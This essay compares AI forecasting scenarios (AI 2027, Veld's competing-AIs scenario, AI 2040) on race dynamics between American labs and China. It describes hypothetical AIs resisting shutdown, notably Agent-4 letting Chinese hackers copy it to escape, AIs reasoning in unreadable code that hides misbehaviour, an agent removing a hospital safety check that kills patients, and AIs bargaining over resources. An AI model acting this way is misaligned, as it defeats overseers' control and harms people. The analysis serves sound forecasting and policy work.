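Gatlen, who published a long response to the scenario, expects companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta to remain serious competitors even in a fast takeoff. These companies can use the leading company's released models, read its papers and recruit its staff. Top researchers are scarce and take time to settle into a new job, so no company can quickly hire a much better team. Gatlen also doubts that the government would anger Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI by favouring one company or merging them all.

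The point about researchers applies mainly while people still do the research. The political point is stronger, and AI 2027 partly concedes it in a note. If the rivals' chief executives resisted, taking their datacenters would be a "huge political and legal nightmare", though the government might win them over by giving them a place in the project.

Scott Alexander had already replied to the general complaint, in a passage that Gatlen quotes. He wrote that most industries have a technological leader, even if it is only a few months ahead, and that he expects the intelligence explosion to turn a small lead in time into a big gap in capability. Under the story's multipliers, a rival that stayed exactly one month behind OpenBrain would be about a quarter of a research-year behind in January 2027, 1.7 research-years behind in August, and 12 to 15 behind in November. The November gap would be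 much larger than DeepCent's in August, when a two-month lag equaled 2.7 research-years.

So American companies could stay close in time and still fall far behind in capability. Alexander's reply explains why one month would matter, but not why OpenBrain's rivals are at least six months behind in July. Gatlen also asks why DeepCent stays close when the American companies don't. In the story, it stays close because China steals Agent-2. That explanation is consistent, but it makes second place depend on one successful spying operation.

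On AXRP in August 2026, Lifland largely accepted the criticism. OpenAI seemed to be ahead when the authors started work in early 2024, and they assumed one company would stay ahead. The race looked closer by the time they published, but changing the number of leaders would have affected the whole story. He now thinks a close race is more likely, and that the authors could probably have foreseen it. OpenAI's early advantage came mostly from being first to use much more compute, so they should have expected a more even spread of compute to make the race closer.

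The scenario's compute supplement predicted an even spread, with the largest two or three companies each having 15 to 20% of the world's compute. Against rivals that size, OpenBrain's lead over other American companies has to come from better algorithms and from keeping them secret.

Compute has become more evenly distributed among the leading companies. According to forecasts cited by Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic will each have 5 to 6 gigawatts of datacenter capacity by the end of 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also released major models within weeks of one another that autumn, which is hard to reconcile with one company being six months ahead and able to wait.

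METR's assessment is a reason for caution, because progress in Anthropic's models seems to have sped up more than progress across all developers taken together. If that difference is real and lasts, Anthropic could pull away from the others.

### A scenario with two close rivals

The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control* (2026) replays 2027 with a closer race among American companies. Steven Veld wrote it during a research fellowship, with help from Lifland and Kokotajlo. Two more invented companies, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, start the year one month behind OpenBrain. Veld also has Agent-4 fight back instead of letting OpenBrain shut it down, as it does in AI 2027's slowdown ending.

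The closer race brings powerful models to the public sooner. In May and June, some executives want to save their chips for research, but they lose to others who argue that their companies need customers and investors to pay for more chips. The new agents can do a large share of software engineering and other remote work. One of them, from NeuroMorph, removes a safety check from a hospital's medication software, and four patients die. The deaths lead to protests and closer government oversight, so officials are better prepared when evidence against Agent-4 leaks in October.

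The one-month gap doesn't last, even though the story is about a close race. OpenBrain and NeuroMorph let their models reason in an internal code that people can't read. Elaris keeps its models reasoning in readable text for longer and falls behind, despite having more compute. By August OpenBrain's lead is growing, as Alexander's argument would suggest, and in October its two rivals merge.

At first, China's position is much the same as in AI 2027. DeepCent is more than six months behind and steals Agent-2 early in the year. The difference comes in October, when Agent-4 expects OpenBrain to shut it down and deliberately lets Chinese hackers copy it. DeepCent's own model learns from the copy, and the President orders OpenBrain to stop running Agent-4. By early November, China is ahead. The President then has most of OpenBrain's compute sold to Elaris, and in December the United States narrowly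 regains the lead.

China's brief lead therefore comes mainly from Agent-4's plan to escape, which could have worked just as well with only one American company. Kokotajlo, commenting on the new scenario, admits that Agent-4's quiet acceptance of shutdown was a flaw in AI 2027.

But the number of American companies does affect China's chances. The scenario has Chinese spies in all three companies. A model one month behind the best would be almost as useful to steal as the best one. In AI 2027, by the summer of 2027, OpenBrain's American rivals have nothing DeepCent needs.

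A close rival to OpenBrain also gives the United States a backup model. When the United States shuts down Agent-4, it still has Elaris's model, Elara-3, and is behind China for only about a month. In AI 2027's slowdown ending, by contrast, OpenBrain has to rebuild from an older model. That sets it back about three months, and it isn't clearly ahead again until February.

The spare is useful only because Elara-3 turns out to be trustworthy. Veld assumed that making AIs safe would be slightly easier than in AI 2027 and that the US government would react more competently, and says Elaris's success is partly due to Veld's own optimism about safety. Kokotajlo found the upheaval and treaty a little too fast and too optimistic, though similar things often happen in the group's tabletop exercises. Kokotajlo wrote that the United States would perhaps have kept racing and won.

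Veld argues that more companies produce a wider variety of AIs, both good and bad. Suppose each company has an independent 20% chance of building a trustworthy one. Going from one company to three raises the chance that at least one succeeds from 20% to 49%, but it also raises the chance that at least one fails from 80% to 99%. Real companies use similar methods, so they would probably succeed or fail together more often than this example assumes.

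Lifland expects a close race to make the companies trust one another less, but also to make it harder for one of them to gain too much power. That protection could disappear if the government backed one company, which could then probably crush its competitors even if their models were nearly as good.

### Conflicts between the AIs

Gatlen thinks the leading AI might itself waste some of the lead. In the race ending, Agent-4 builds Agent-5 in about a month and trusts it to serve Agent-4's goals. Gatlen gives only a 21% chance that Agent-4 would be satisfied that quickly with its control over a successor. If it weren't, he gives a 58% chance that it would stall for at least three months. Together these figures imply about a 46% chance of a delay of at least three months, which is longer than OpenBrain's two-month lead.

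They are admittedly intuitions. Gatlen also expects a competitor's progress to pressure Agent-4 to build its successor anyway, so some of the lead might survive.

A bigger capability gap could also make it harder for the AIs to strike a deal. Gatlen asks how DeepCent's AI could check that a much more capable Agent-5 wasn't cheating when they designed a joint successor. As an alternative, Gatlen imagines a lottery in which the losing AI is deleted. If a fight had a 50% chance of destroying both AIs, a 40% chance of Agent-5 winning and a 10% chance of DeepCent's AI winning, a lottery with 80% odds for Agent-5 and 20% for DeepCent's AI would double each one's chance of winning. But neither could be sure that the other would accept losing.

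In Gatlen's lottery, the stronger AI gets better odds. But a narrow lead may not help much against an opponent that is more willing to fight. In Veld's scenario, Elara-3 and the United States would probably win a war, but Elara-3 wants to avoid one, so it accepts a quarter of the resources in space. DeepCent's AI gets half, and Agent-4 gets the other quarter.

### Whether China has merged its AI companies

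In the story, Chinese companies are sharing model weights and dividing work among their datacenters by the end of 2026. The real companies still appear to be competing. In written testimony for a congressional hearing in April 2026, Kyle Chan described Chinese AI companies, particularly startups, as short of compute and capital. They were trying to make their models more efficient because they couldn't match American spending.

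Later evidence also suggests that China doesn't yet have a national project that directs most new chips to one place, though it doesn't rule out quiet cooperation or a future merger. In September, an American advisory accused six separate Chinese companies of copying US models. DeepSeek plans to install its own chips in Inner Mongolia, and the large Chinese sites that Epoch AI has described each hold only 3 or 4% of the country's compute.

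A merger would also give China less computing power than it does in the story. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*, Chinese companies together owned just over 5% of the computing power of the leading AI chips at the end of 2025, less than each of the top American cloud companies. Adding Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggled chips brings the Chinese share to about 8%, compared with 10% in the story in August 2027.

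Chinese companies share some of their work by publishing model weights. This spreads ideas without a merger, but American companies can use the same models, and publishing them doesn't give anyone more chips.

### What a merger gains and loses

In AI 2027, merging lets China's researchers pool their data, discoveries and chips. One site can train a new model while another runs experiments and a third produces training data. But about half of China's AI compute is still outside the merged group in mid-2026, according to the scenario's notes. Some of it runs recommendation systems for social networks and other services, and much of the rest is in small, scattered clusters.

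Pooling chips has diminishing returns. If ten equal companies merged, the new project would have ten times the compute of each, but Kokotajlo and Lifland guess it would work only 2.5 times as fast. The merger would save a lot of duplicated work if the companies were all running the same experiments, but if they were trying different ideas, the country would give up ten approaches for one faster one.

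AI 2027 doesn't describe any harm to China from losing this variety, but Veld's scenario has an American example. Elaris delays using the unreadable code because it makes misbehaviour harder to catch, and falls behind. It adopts the code in the summer, but by then it can use NeuroMorph's research into models' inner workings to avoid the earlier problems. By November, its model is the only leading American one the government is willing to rely on. If all three companies had been a single project following OpenBrain's approach, the government might have had no leading American model it was willing to rely on.

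The single site is also an obvious target. American officials in AI 2027 ask for plans to attack Chinese datacenters, and a missile strike on the Centralized Development Zone could destroy more than half of China's AI compute. But concentration helps protect against hackers, because China can cut one site off from outside networks more easily than many. China also leaves chips at poorly protected sites out of the project to guard against hacking.

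A competitive industry like America's gives spies more ways in, as well as more companies to spy on.

China's advantage from merging also depends on the Americans staying divided. If the White House gave OpenBrain its rivals' datacenters, the company would have two and a half times as much compute and, by Kokotajlo and Lifland's guess, would work about 1.4 times as fast. China has already pooled nearly everything it can, so it has no similar reserve.

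### How AI 2040 gives up the lead

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is a plan for avoiding this race, which the group recommends but does not predict. Without government action, superintelligence would arrive in 2030, but in the plan the United States and China delay it until 2040. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes the basic idea as an arms control deal, in which each country can take time to make its AI safe without worrying that the other is racing ahead.

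Both countries first have to find almost all of the chips. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* explains that they then move them to licensed datacenters, where the other side's auditors can check what the chips are doing. More auditors watch the chip factories. The monitoring technology would take a year or two to prepare. The aim is for each country to be confident that it can see at least 98.5% of the other's chips.

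China is estimated to have roughly 3 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026, so a secret project using 1.5% of them would have about 45,000. That is little more than half the number at Huawei's Horinger site, and OpenAI has about 150 times as many. A secret project of that size would struggle to catch up through its own research.

In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman argues that inspections don't settle who should be ahead. The plan gives China access to algorithms, time for its companies to catch up and eventually a place near the frontier. Those terms would attract Beijing, but Friedman thinks they are the ones Washington is most likely to reject. China would see a deal that preserved a decisive American lead as an attempt to hold it back.

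The larger a country's lead, the more it has to give up by signing a treaty. In the race ending of AI 2027, China is three months behind and offers large concessions for a treaty, but the US President refuses because America is winning.

Kokotajlo suggests that the United States regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. Rodriguez and Cox report the reasoning that Chinese progress largely depends on American progress, so slowing the United States would slow China too. In AI 2027's slowdown ending, however, DeepCent makes up its two-month lag soon after OpenBrain slows down. By then, OpenBrain has caught the last spy and locked down its best models, and DeepCent's AIs can do the research themselves. If China stays close today by copying, an American slowdown would shrink the lead less now than after AI has taken over the research.
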